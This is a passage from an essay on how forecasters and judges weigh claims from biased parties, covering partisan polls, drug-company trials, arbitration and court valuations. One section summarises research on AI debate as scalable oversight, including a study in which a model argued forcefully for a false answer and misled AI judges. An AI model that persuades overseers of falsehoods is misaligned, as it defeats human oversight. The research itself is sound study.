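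Listeners are also not sceptical enough when an adviser says nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player a number from 1 to 5 and a choice between reporting it truthfully and saying nothing. The other player, the listener, then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the listener earned more when it was accurate. Players reported high numbers and hid low ones, although unravelling should have led everyone with a number above 1 to report it. Listeners who heard nothing guessed too high, but repeated feedback about the true numbers made them more sceptical.

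Competition seems to help more in these games than in games where people can lie. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2019), an experiment with a similar design, found that competition led players to reveal significantly more and left listeners better off, though some information stayed hidden. This fits the theory that opponents help most when evidence is verifiable.

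### Adversaries, penalties and neutral investigators

Legal scholars have long debated whether courts learn more from two opposing sides or from a judge who investigates. Block, Parker and co-authors (2000) compared the two in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. The parties questioned each other in the adversarial version, and the judge asked the questions in the inquisitorial version. Anyone caught lying or embellishing lost their entire payoff.

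When only one party knew the hidden facts, the judge's questions uncovered more of them than the adversarial system did. The adversarial system did better when the other party had at least some hint of the facts, because that party then knew what to ask. So if only the carmakers know what an airbag costs, an independent engineer is likely to be more useful than a poorly informed opponent.

In *Nothing but the Truth?* (2008), Boudreau and McCubbins had subjects answer mathematics questions after hearing from two experts who knew the answers and had opposing incentives. Game theory predicted that the experts' statements would be worthless, but the experts told the truth often enough to improve the subjects' answers. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification improved both the experts' honesty and the subjects' answers. So did letting the experts exchange reasons for their statements.

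A follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), separated subjects who were good at mathematics from those who were not. Competing testimony alone didn't bring the weaker group up to the level of the stronger one, but penalties and verification did. This is encouraging for a forecaster who lacks technical knowledge but can find out which statements carry a penalty. Albertazzi and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since their listeners still had to guess when reports conflicted, even though lies were costly. One difference is that Boudreau and McCubbins deducted a fixed sum for any false statement, whereas Albertazzi and colleagues charged little for small lies.

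### Two AI debaters and a judge

AI researchers have begun to run similar experiments because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers to a judge who knows less than either model. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases.

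*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) first tested debate with people as the debaters. The questions were about a long passage that only the debaters could read, and judges saw their arguments and short quotations from it. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

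The debaters had an advantage because they could read the passage, and quotations from it are verifiable evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested how much this mattered by adding questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could but was less capable than they were. All of the judges were AI models. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Debate also beat having the judges answer alone on the passage questions, but the results were mixed on the others. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

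Judges in real disputes often already have opinions. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate made them about 10% more accurate overall than consultancy did, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The gain in accuracy was about 15% for people with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics.

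Nearly all of these debates were between one right answer and one wrong one, so the judge only had to choose. When two lobbies give different prices for an airbag, both can be wrong, and a judge who gets better at spotting the stronger argument may still settle on a bad number. Debaters who can't point to a shared text may also win because of their style. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one small AI model gave a correct answer, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a model of the same type judged the debate. The judges often chose the false answer, in many cases with high confidence.

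## Partisan polls and company-sponsored drug trials

In a laboratory game, the computer reveals the true number after each round. Most public disputes are never settled, or are settled only once, so nobody can measure how far each side's claims tend to stray from the truth. Elections are an exception because the votes settle the question, and two years later the same two parties publish claims about the next election. Drug makers also repeatedly test their products against their rivals'.

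### Why published polls flatter their sponsors

An internal poll is a survey that a campaign, or a group allied with it, pays for to plan its strategy. Askarinam (2024), in *In defense of internal polling*, writes that the campaign owns the results and normally keeps them private. When they become public, it's usually because someone on the campaign's side wanted them released. In December 2023, for example, the press obtained a poll showing Bernie Moreno ahead in Ohio's Republican Senate primary. The campaign's memo also mentioned a poll from several months earlier that showed Moreno in a weaker position, which the campaign had never published.

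This selection produces bias even if every poll is conducted honestly. Suppose a race is tied and a campaign surveys 600 voters each week. Its candidate's measured lead will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the campaign publishes only the best of every four polls, its candidate will appear to lead by about 4 points on average.

*Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, from forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, adds that campaigns may run several versions of the same poll with different assumptions about who will vote, then share the most flattering. Polls that campaigns keep private can also be biased. After the 2012 election, a reporter obtained Mitt Romney's internal polls and found that they had overstated his position by almost 5 points on average. Pollsters don't like giving candidates bad news, and a campaign can tolerate a constant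 error because it mainly needs to know which states are closer than others.

Some analysts trust internal polls more than public ones, because a campaign that spends millions of dollars based on a poll needs it to be right. Pollsters also have reputations to protect, though the damage from a bad poll may not last long. In 2014 a poll by John McLaughlin's firm showed the Republican congressman Eric Cantor 34 points ahead in a primary that he lost by 11. Nearly a dozen Republican strategists then told a reporter that they tried to steer clients away from the firm, but Donald Trump hired it in 2016.

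### How large the sponsor effect is

The sponsor effect is the measured shift in a poll's result towards whoever paid for it. National Journal's *What Makes A Poll Partisan?* describes political scientist Charles Franklin's study of the 2000 and 2002 elections, in which partisan polls overstated their own candidate's support by about 2.9 points and understated the opponent's by about as much, adding almost 6 points to the candidate's lead.

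That agrees with Silver's rule of thumb from around 2010, which HuffPost described in an analysis of that year's midterm elections. Silver subtracted six points from the sponsor's lead, so a tie in a Democratic poll became a six-point Republican lead. HuffPost also cited academic estimates of two to four points. Part of the disagreement may be about units, since shifting each candidate's share by three points in opposite directions changes the lead by six. For recent presidential races, Silver Bulletin estimates the effect at about three points on the lead, and slightly more for congressional races.

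These averages hide large differences between the parties. HuffPost compared 136 internal polls from the last 50 days of the 2010 campaign with the results. On average, they overstated the sponsor's margin by 4.5 points, and 70% erred in the sponsor's favour. Democrats' polls overstated their side's margin by an average of 8.3 points, and Republicans' polls by 1.5. The table gives these figures by type of race, along with two values calculated from them: the gap between the two sides' average errors and the error of their midpoint.

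| 2010 internal polls | Democratic polls' bias towards Democrats | Republican polls' bias towards Republicans | Gap | Midpoint's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 136 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 9.8 | 3.4 too Democratic |
| House (115) | 9.7 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 4.4 too Democratic |
| Senate (21) | 3.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 too Republican |

Applying the six-point rule to both parties' polls would not have made the midpoint more accurate, because taking the same amount off each side's claim leaves the midpoint unchanged. The Democratic polls would still have been 2.3 points too Democratic, and the Republican polls would have become 4.5 points too Democratic, so their average would again have missed by 3.4 points.

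The two sides' polls were about 10 points apart in both House and Senate races, but the midpoint between them differed. One explanation is that each side slanted its polls by about 5 points and something else pushed both sides' polls in the same direction. HuffPost suggests that in the House races this may have been a late swing against incumbents, since many of the Democratic polls came from Republican-leaning districts with Democratic incumbents. The figures would look the same if the Democrats had slanted their House polls more, and 21 Senate polls are too few to show which explanation is right. Independent polls of the same races could distinguish a slant from a late swing.

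HuffPost's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a Democratic and a Republican poll of the same race would have bracketed the result, though it did not pair the polls to measure this directly. Democratic polls leaned towards their sponsor 90% of the time and Republican ones 55% of the time. If their errors were otherwise unrelated, the two polls would have bracketed the result in 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 54% of cases. The range between them, about 10 points wide, would therefore have contained the result only about half the time, and less often if both polls missed the same late swing.

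### When one party publishes more polls

Often only one party releases its polls. The other party's private polls are probably unfavourable, as the theory of disclosure predicts. CNN's *Republican internal polling signals a Democratic rout* (2020) reported a correlation of 0.96 since 2004 between the Democrats' share of released partisan polls and the November result. That correlation was based on only about eight elections, and the measure predicted the next one poorly. From April to early July 2020, Democratic groups released 17 House polls and Republican groups released none. CNN took this as support for public polls that favoured Democrats by double digits. The Democrats won the national House vote by about 3 points and lost seats.

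The same signal did better in 2026. Wyhof-Rudnick (2026), in *Why does every poll seem to show a tossup now?*, found that 80.7% of the House polls parties had released by mid-September were Democratic, a higher share than in 2018. In November, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026) reported in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that the Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points.

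Wyhof-Rudnick also found that 77% of the Democratic polls showed the candidates within five points of each other, even in safe or hopeless districts. In 2018, donations to Democratic candidates had risen most where a New York Times poll showed the candidate narrowly behind. Campaigns noticed and began releasing more polls that showed a close race. A Democrat who is 10 points ahead may therefore prefer to publish a poll showing a lead of 3. A forecaster who assumes that every sponsor exaggerates its own lead, and so subtracts 3 points, would predict a tie in a race the Democrat leads by 10.

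The best-known imbalance came in the 2022 Senate races. Angert, Burkhardt and colleagues (2022) classified polls of close Senate races from the last ten weeks of the 2018 and 2022 campaigns. In 2018 nonpartisan polls dominated the closing weeks, and the two parties had about equal numbers of polls. In 2022 pro-Republican polls outnumbered pro-Democratic ones by almost two to one. In the final week the ratio was more than two to one, and there were almost as many pro-Republican polls as nonpartisan ones.

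Partisan polls probably have a modest effect on polling averages. If 40% of the polls leaned 3 points towards the Republicans, 20% leaned 3 points towards the Democrats and the rest were neutral, a simple average would be 0.6 of a point too Republican. Split Ticket's *Are GOP-Leaning Pollsters Biasing The Averages?* compared nonpartisan polls from the last two weeks with the averages published by FiveThirtyEight, which gave better and more recent polls more weight. It found that partisan polls had moved FiveThirtyEight's averages towards the Republicans by only 0.3 of a point overall.

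The largest shift was 2.4 points in Pennsylvania, where it changed the apparent winner. Nonpartisan polls had Democrat John Fetterman ahead by 1.9 points, while FiveThirtyEight's average had Republican Mehmet Oz ahead by 0.5. Fetterman won by about 5. Polls can also do harm before an election shows how accurate they were. The Spokesman-Review reported that surveys showing Republican strength, often from the same partisan firms, encouraged the belief that a Republican wave was coming and drew Democratic money away from more vulnerable candidates.

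### Errors that both parties' pollsters share

Nonpartisan polls also understated the Democrats in many of the 2022 races, so a perfect balance of partisan polls would not have removed the error. The 2014 elections are a clearer case. HuffPost compared 1,740 public polls of that year's Senate and governors' races with the results. On average, Democratic pollsters overstated the Democrats' margin by nearly 5 points, and Republican pollsters overstated it by 3.2 points. Republican pollsters were still more favourable to Republicans than other pollsters were, as in earlier midterms, but polls of every kind missed in the same direction. The two parties' averages were less than 2 points apart, and their midpoint was about 4 points from the actual result.

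A forecaster might try to subtract this shared error too, using the record from previous elections. In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini pointed out that summer Senate polls had overstated Democrats by about 6 points over the last four election cycles. Strength In Numbers, Morris's newsletter, tested whether past errors predict the next one, using Senate polls back to 1998.

The bias of polls in past elections barely predicts their bias in the next one. For each extra point of Democratic bias in the previous four elections, the next August's polls had about 0.57 of a point more, but the standard error was 0.38, so the true relationship could be zero. Based on past bias, the 2014 polls should have understated the Democrats by 2 points, but the August polls overstated them by 7. Subtracting the past bias would have improved the August averages in 9 of 14 elections but made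 the final averages worse in 10 of 14. In 2022 it would have moved every race 3 points towards the Republicans and increased the error in all eight key Senate contests. RealClearPolitics, a site that averages polls, made a correction of this kind that year.

Part of the reason is that pollsters try to fix their mistakes. Polls had underrated Trump's support in three presidential elections in a row. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted their samples by party or past vote, which is one way to allow for missing Republicans. In 2026 it was the Democrats' advantage that polling averages generally understated, though they captured the direction of the election, according to *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026). Morris puts the average miss at 3.5 points,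 against a typical 2.8 since 1998, and Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

Rothschild suggests that the pollsters' corrections may have helped cause this miss. Morris mostly blames pollsters' models of who will vote, and the models that relied most on people's past voting seem to have done worst. The two explanations are compatible, since in both, pollsters assumed the new electorate would resemble the old one. Anyone who had taken a further 3 points off the Democrats' leads, to allow for the polls' recent record, would have missed by 6.5 points instead of 3.5.

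### Correcting for the sponsor

The sponsor effect is more predictable than the shared error, and forecasters correct for it. Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* explains how its 2024 presidential model did so. The model fits a trend line to all the polls of a state, measures how far each firm's polls usually fall from the line (the firm's house effect), adjusts them by that amount, then refits the line and repeats the process. If a firm has only a few polls, the model treats most of its apparent lean as chance and shrinks its house effect towards zero. It assumes that a poll with a partisan sponsor exaggerates by about 3 points until the record shows otherwise.

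Rasmussen Reports had a house effect of 2.6 points towards the Republicans. The model therefore adjusted a Rasmussen poll with Trump ahead by 1 point to a lead of about 2 points for Kamala Harris.

The model subtracts each firm's lean, which it measures against other polls rather than election results, with the most highly rated nonpartisan firms as the anchor. This can remove the sponsor's slant, but if the anchor is off by 4 points, the corrected poll will be too.

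The gain from the correction is hard to judge. In October 2024 the Trump campaign released internal polls that, after adjustment, almost exactly matched the public averages in each state. Silver Bulletin takes this as a sign that the bias is highly predictable. But the agreement is partly built in, because the size of the adjustment depended on how far Trump's polls differed from the public ones. If the corrected polls always match the public average, they also add little to it, and Silver Bulletin itself advises that internal polls usually contribute more noise than signal. Split Ticket similarly found that year that using only high-quality nonpartisan polls would have left its averages unchanged or moved them slightly towards the Republicans.

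Correcting for a sponsor's lean should matter most where independent polls are scarce, but there the forecaster has little to measure that lean against. Angert and colleagues add that a wrong estimate of house effects does the most harm when one party supplies most of the partisan polls, because the errors no longer cancel out. Independent polls can also be wrong in the same direction as the sponsor's. Washington Monthly (2026) reports that in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary that year, internal polls gave Abdul El-Sayed double-digit leads over Haley Stevens, while other spring polls showed a much closer race. Several late independent polls agreed with the internal ones, but the candidates finished about one point apart.

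### Drug makers that test each other's products

Drug companies' trials of antipsychotics, the drugs used to treat schizophrenia, have produced plainly contradictory claims. This happened even though drug trials seem better protected against slant than polls, since companies must plan a trial in advance and patients usually don't know which drug they are taking. Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed company-funded trials that compared two of the newer antipsychotics directly, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). In 90% of the trials, the reported overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. When two rivals each tested the same pair of drugs, they tended to reach opposite conclusions.

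The three results in the title can't all be right on the same measure, and a circle like this lets a forecaster estimate the bias without knowing which drug is best. Suppose that on a symptom scale the maker of A reports that A beats B by 4 points, the maker of B that B beats C by 4, and the maker of C that C beats A by 4. The true differences around the circle must add up to zero, but the reported ones add up to 12, so the trials contain 12 points of error in their sponsors' favour, or 4 each on average. Network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons among many treatments, uses the same check for inconsistency.

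A company can bias a trial towards its own drug without faking data. Heres and colleagues looked for possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistical methods, and the wording and publication of the results. A company can give the rival drug at too low a dose, which makes it look weak, or raise the dose too quickly, which causes side effects. It can exclude patients who do badly on its own drug. It can also emphasise whichever measure came out best, and publish one good result several times, so that a doctor who counts papers counts it more than once.

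Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of industry studies would. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their results less often, so a forecaster should read the results before the conclusions.

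Some of Cochrane's ratio could have an innocent explanation, since companies pay for trials of drugs that they already have good reason to think will work. But that can't explain why two rivals reach opposite answers about the same pair of drugs. Standard checks of study quality don't explain the ratio, because industry studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which drug. More likely causes are choices that these checks don't cover, such as the rival drug's dose.

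The direction of the bias is therefore highly predictable, and among the antipsychotic makers it seems to have been roughly symmetrical. Its size is much less certain. Nineteen papers in Cochrane's review reported effect sizes, but these were too inconsistent to combine, so forecasters have no correction for drug trials comparable to taking 3 points off a partisan poll. They can still treat a win in a company's own trial as weak evidence and a loss, a claim against interest, as much stronger evidence.

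Rival trials of the same two drugs also give a range of estimates. If olanzapine's maker finds olanzapine better and risperidone's maker finds risperidone better, that range includes no difference. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone better than quetiapine. The Carlat Psychiatry Report described the differences as small in the title of its 2009 article, *Small Efficacy Differences Between Atypicals in Treating Schizophrenia*. The pooled data support two of the three claims in the title of the paper by Heres and colleagues, but not the claim that quetiapine beats olanzapine. Someone who assumed that the rivals' claims cancelled out would have been nearly right about the size of the differences but would have missed which drugs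 were better.

Pooling trials can't remove a flaw they all share, and it favours whichever company funded the most trials. An independent trial is a useful check. The US government funded one, CATIE, which compared four of the newer drugs with perphenazine, a much older one. Fewer patients stopped taking olanzapine than the other drugs, but it had the worst metabolic side effects. Critics argued over the doses, as they had with the companies' trials. According to *CATIE's surprises*, some attributed olanzapine's advantage to its higher dosing, since patients on ziprasidone received about 30% less than the equivalent dose.

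CATIE also found that perphenazine was not significantly worse than any of the four newer drugs, measured by how long patients stayed on their treatment. Averaging any number of the companies' trials of one new drug against another could not have shown this. The companies disagreed about which new drug was best, but they all gained if doctors believed new drugs were better than old ones.

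## Arbitrators and courts choosing between two parties' numbers

Like forecasters, arbitrators and judges often have to settle on a single number after hearing claims from two interested parties. Their decisions are weaker evidence than election results, because nobody can measure the fair wage for a police officer or the value of a family firm that has never been for sale. The records show how experienced people choose between rival numbers, but only occasionally whether they chose well.

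Courts may also differ in how they value business interests. According to TaxProf Blog's *Granato: Conflicting Values In Judicial Valuations*, Andrew Granato assembled 52,000 pages of opinions, briefs and expert reports from three kinds of US case in which judges must make such valuations. The three courts relied on almost entirely separate expert witnesses and financial scholarship, so a forecaster can't assume a judge's figure is correct.

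### How arbitrators settle pay disputes

A New Jersey law required arbitration when towns and their police officers couldn't agree on pay. If both sides consented, the arbitrator could award any figure, as in conventional arbitration. Otherwise the arbitrator had to pick one side's final offer. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1984) studied the law's first two years in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*.

The unions won a high proportion of the final-offer cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the arbitrators were nonetheless impartial and applied the same standards under both procedures. The unions seem to have won so often because they were more afraid of losing than the towns were, and so asked for less. Pay rises were smaller on average under final-offer arbitration, and varied less.

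Suppose that arbitrators' views of a fair raise average 7%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that each arbitrator chooses the offer closer to their own view. If the union asks for 7.5% and the town offers 5%, the union will win 77% of the time, but the average award will be 6.9%. We therefore can't tell much about arbitrators' bias from a party's win rate unless we also know how ambitious its claims were.

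Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied all 18 years of the New Jersey system. The parties were more successful at constructing and presenting their offers when they hired expert agents than when they acted on their own. One possible reason is that people sincerely overrate their own case. If so, a claim may be too extreme even to serve the party making it.

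In conventional arbitration, it is hard to tell whether arbitrators split the difference. If both sides have a good idea of what award the arbitrator will think fair, they will place their offers on either side of it. The award will then fall near the midpoint even if the arbitrator ignores the offers. Researchers can avoid this problem by using hypothetical cases, in which they can set the offers and the facts separately.

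Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, gave practising arbitrators 25 cases to decide. The results supported a model in which, in conventional arbitration, the award is a compromise between the arbitrator's own view of the facts and the parties' offers, and the offers count for less when they are far apart. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrators picked the offer nearer to their own view. That view was much the same under both procedures.

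Suppose the facts point to a 6% rise and the town offers 6%. If the union asks for 10% and the arbitrator gives half the weight to the facts and half to the midpoint of the two offers, the award is 7%. If the union asks for 20% and the weight on the midpoint falls to a fifth, the award is 7.4%. An arbitrator who split the difference would have awarded 8% in the first case and 13% in the second. Parties can therefore still manipulate awards, as Bazerman and Farber conclude, but only to a limited extent.

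Bloom (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, found that arbitrators in conventional arbitration tended to split the difference, with virtually no sign that they also took systematic account of the facts. Much of the variation in awards remained unexplained, so the arbitrators may have responded to facts that Bloom's data didn't capture.

The disagreement matters less to someone forecasting the award itself. If Bloom is right, the midpoint of the final offers is a good guess at what an arbitrator will award, whatever the fair wage is. The midpoint is a good guess at the fair wage only if the offers already reflect the facts.

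### How much oil reached the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig started an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The US government sued BP, the well's main owner, under a law that sets the maximum fine by the number of barrels spilled. The government claimed 4.19 million barrels had reached the sea, and BP claimed 2.45 million. At the top rate of $4,300 a barrel, the difference changed the maximum fine by about $7.5 billion.

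In the Deepwater Horizon case, both sides agreed that ships had collected 810,000 barrels of oil before it touched the water, so the experts argued about the total that had left the reservoir. The government put that total at 5.0 million barrels and BP put it at 3.26 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015).

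| Expert | Testified for | Best estimate (millions of barrels) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dykhuizen | US government | 5.0 | 3.5–6.0 |
| Griffiths | US government | 5.0 | 4.3–5.5 |
| Kelkar | US government | none given | 4.5–5.4 |
| Pooladi-Darvish | US government | none given | 5.0–5.3 |
| Blunt | BP | 3.26 | 2.9–3.7 |
| Gringarten | BP | none given | 2.4–3.0 |

Judge Carl Barbier found that 4.0 million barrels had left the reservoir and that 3.19 million of them had reached the sea. The midpoint of the two sides' totals was 4.13 million, only 3% higher than his total. But Barbier wrote that no one could know the volume precisely, and he didn't explain why the evidence pointed to 4.0 million instead of 3.8 or 4.2 million. So the ruling's closeness to the midpoint is poor evidence that the midpoint was right.

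If Barbier's figure of 4.0 million is correct, five of the six experts' ranges did not include the true value. Only Dykhuizen's range, the widest, included it. The other three government experts' ranges all started at 4.3 million or higher, and neither BP expert's range went above 3.7 million.

The ruling also shows that much of the gap came from a single input. Blunt, one of BP's experts, estimated the total by multiplying together the oil connected to the well (112 million barrels), the compressibility of the rock and fluids, and the fall in reservoir pressure (1,367 pounds per square inch). The two sides disagreed most about the compressibility of the rock. Blunt used 6.35 microsips, or millionths per pound per square inch. The government used 12, and pointed out that BP itself had called 12 the "most likely" value while trying to stop the leak.

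Blunt's lower value came from laboratory tests of rock from the well. The government argued that the tests were biased because 21 of the 44 samples were too fragile to use and only the strongest rock remained. The laboratory tested only three samples for compressibility.

If nothing else in the calculation changes, the disputed 5.65 microsips are worth about 0.87 million barrels (5.65 millionths × 112 million × 1,367), half of the gap between the two sides. Adding this to Blunt's estimate gives about 4.13 million barrels, close to Barbier's finding, though Barbier didn't say this point was decisive. A forecaster could have learned more by asking which value of this one input was right than by comparing the totals.

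The two sides' estimates were also closer for the end of the spill than for its early weeks. BP estimated a flow of about 45,000 barrels a day in mid-July, and the government estimated about 53,000. BP's estimate for mid-May was between 24,900 and 34,900, while the government's for late May was about 60,000. BP argued that cement and damaged equipment had held the oil back until they wore away. The government argued that these obstacles mattered little after a few days, and that the flow slowly fell as the reservoir emptied.

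Barbier's finding exposed BP to a fine of up to $13.7 billion, according to *3.19 Million Barrels Spilled, BP Faces $13.7 Billion in Fines* (2015), published by GOMURC, a group of universities that study the Gulf. BP settled before Barbier set the amount, agreeing to a $5.5 billion penalty within a wider settlement of about $20.8 billion. The penalty was about $1,700 a barrel on Barbier's figure, $2,200 on BP's and $1,300 on the government's. The law allowed all three rates, so the penalty doesn't show which volume was right.

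### The settlements behind a billion-dollar estimate

Garlock Sealing Technologies, which made asbestos gaskets, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Before the company could set money aside for victims, a court had to estimate what it owed to people who had or would later develop mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Garlock proposed $125 million, while lawyers for the claimants urged $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Hughes Hubbard's *In re Garlock Sealing Technologies* (2014) reports that the hearing lasted 17 days and included 29 witnesses.

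Much of the gap came from the two sides' methods. The claimants extrapolated from what Garlock had paid to settle earlier cases. Garlock wanted the court to estimate its "legal liability", meaning what it would owe if courts decided the claims on their merits. Hodges accepted Garlock's method and its figure of $125 million, of which $100 million was for future claimants (*Order Estimating Aggregate Liability*, 2014).

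Judge George Hodges set aside Garlock's settlement history because claimants' lawyers had distorted it. A person with mesothelioma has often breathed in dust from many companies' products, and Garlock's share of the blame depends on how many. Suppose a jury awards $2 million, split equally among the responsible companies. If the evidence points to 19 other companies, Garlock owes $100,000. If the claimant's lawyers mention only four others, Garlock owes $400,000, and it will pay more to settle if it expects to lose that much.

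Hodges let Garlock fully investigate 15 settled cases and found that the claimants' side had withheld evidence of exposure to other products in every one. Hodges acknowledged that the 15 were not a random sample of the thousands of cases Garlock had settled. But Debevoise's *Court Rules That Due to Misrepresentations by Plaintiffs' Firms, Garlock's Settlement History* (2014) explains that the evidence convinced the court that past settlements didn't reflect Garlock's actual liability.

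The midpoint of the two sides' figures would have been $560 million to $710 million, about five times the court's estimate. Forecasters can correct for bias by comparing a party's past estimates with past outcomes, but only if neither party has distorted those outcomes. Here the past settlements were inflated, so checking the claimants' past estimates against them would also have misled a forecaster.

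The claimants asked Hodges to reopen the record in June 2014, and Claims Journal (2014) reported in December that he had refused. In 2016, Garlock's parent company, EnPro, agreed to a settlement that put $480 million into a trust for asbestos victims, nearly four times the court's estimate. The settlement also covered claims against a related company and ended the risk of an appeal, so the larger sum doesn't show that Hodges's estimate was too low.

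The $480 million settlement suggests that the two sides were partly answering different questions, one about what Garlock would owe if courts had all the evidence and the other about what it would pay to end the litigation. A 2014 forecast of the payment based on the court's figure would have been much too low, although $480 million was still less than half of the claimants' lowest estimate.

### A warning to parties who expect a compromise

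In 1973 Peter Hosta sold the machinery of Buffalo Tool and Die, a toolmaker in New York State, for $2.6 million. The tax on the sale depended on how he divided the price among the machines. The law taxed part of the gain on a machine more heavily if the company had depreciated it since the early 1960s, so Hosta could lower the tax by assigning more of the price to machines with older depreciation.

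Hosta's lawyer presented a list of prices on the evening the parties signed the contract, and the buyers' representative signed the list too. Hosta later argued that this made the prices the result of a bargain between adversaries, but the buyers planned to resell the machines and had little reason to care how the list divided the total. Tannenwald (1980), the US Tax Court judge in the case, noted that when Hosta's own expert disagreed with the list, the expert's figure would almost always have meant more tax.

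The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, started from the prices the machines fetched at auction and in other resales, most of them within a few months. It reduced all the prices by the same percentage to make them total $2.6 million. Tannenwald refused to treat this method as decisive either, because it assumed that every machine had gained value at the same rate and earned the dealers the same margin.

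Tannenwald then urged the two sides to settle. He warned them not to count on "a middle-of-the-road compromise", because the court might find one side's evidence more convincing and inflict a serious financial defeat on the other. The warning was partly meant to save the court's time, but a credible threat should also discourage exaggeration, for the same reason that final-offer arbitration does.

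The warning didn't end even the dispute that prompted it. The following year, in *Buffalo Tool and Die Manufacturing Co., Inc. v. Commissioner*, Tannenwald (1981) had to value 161 machines and a group of 1,101 smaller items.

In *A Role For "Expert Arbitrators" in Resolving Valuation Issues*, Crimm (1992) reviewed Tax Court valuation decisions from 1985 to 1990. In 64 of 184 cases (35%), the court's value exactly matched one expert's, and in 43 of those 64 it was the IRS expert's. When the court chose its own figure, that figure was usually closer to the IRS's than to the taxpayer's.

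Those results include 34 cases out of 184, all about tax shelters, in which the court never set an exact value. Without them, the share of exact matches is 43%. *Transfer Tax Valuation Issues, the Game Theory, and Final Offer Arbitration* (Soled 1997) describes an earlier study by Chelcie Bosland of 133 valuations between 1944 and 1960. The court adopted the taxpayer's figure exactly in 27 and the tax authorities' in another 27, or 41% in all. The two studies covered different mixes of cases, but they give no sign that judges picked one side more often after the warning than before it.

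Judges could reject a compromise before 1980. Soled describes a 1954 case, *Whittemore v. Fitzpatrick*, in which a father had given his sons 600 shares in a family holding company. He valued them at $1,000 each and the tax authorities at $3,228. The court valued them at $1,057 each, half the midpoint of the two figures. The authorities had refused any discount for the difficulty of selling a minority stake in a private company, and the court allowed several.

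Neither Crimm nor Bosland directly tested the warning by measuring whether the parties' claims moved closer together. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Soled cites a 1997 study he co-authored, which found that courts were still prone to compromise and that the warning was largely ignored.

The more recent *Asset and Business Valuation in Estate Tax Cases*, by Mark Jackson, Sonja Pippin and Jeffrey Wong, reports that courts don't simply take the mean of the two sides' values. The three examined 152 decisions, according to Business Valuation Resources' *Tax Court is equally as likely to throw out IRS or taxpayer* (2011). Their explanation of the decisions is less convincing, because the factors differ between versions and may be chance patterns. The 2011 version linked the decisions to the judge's gender and the size of the US deficit, while a later summary instead lists the judge's political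 affiliation and the age and complexity of the case.

The IRS's success in Crimm's cases is only weak evidence that its valuations were more accurate. Crimm points out that the taxpayer usually had the burden of proof, and that the IRS may have gone to trial mainly when its case was strong. A forecaster has no reason to put the burden of proof on either side, and will often face disputes that haven't been selected for the strength of one side's case.

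### Experts whom neither side chose

Litigants can bias the evidence by choosing which honest experts testify, much as campaigns choose which polls to publish. Crimm quotes an English judge who complained in 1876 that a litigant might consult six experts, find three in favour and three against, and call only the first three as witnesses. If the six honest estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of $10,000, the three highest will be about $7,000 too high on average. An opponent who also consults six experts and presents the three lowest estimates will be about $7,000 too low on average.

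If the opponent instead consults only three experts and calls all three to testify, the midpoint of the two sides' figures will be about $3,500 too high. A court can avoid this selection by appointing its own expert, but that expert may still make ordinary errors or share a mistake common to the whole profession.

US federal courts can appoint neutral experts, but Crimm found no reported case in which the Tax Court had done so by 1992. Possible reasons include the lack of a set procedure, uncertainty about who should pay and judges' reluctance to recruit witnesses. The Tax Court had allowed voluntary binding arbitration since 1989, but nobody had used it for a valuation by 1992. Crimm proposed that the parties jointly choose an arbitrator with expertise in the type of asset. Soled preferred to make the judge choose one side's valuation, starting with a limited trial for gift and estate taxes.

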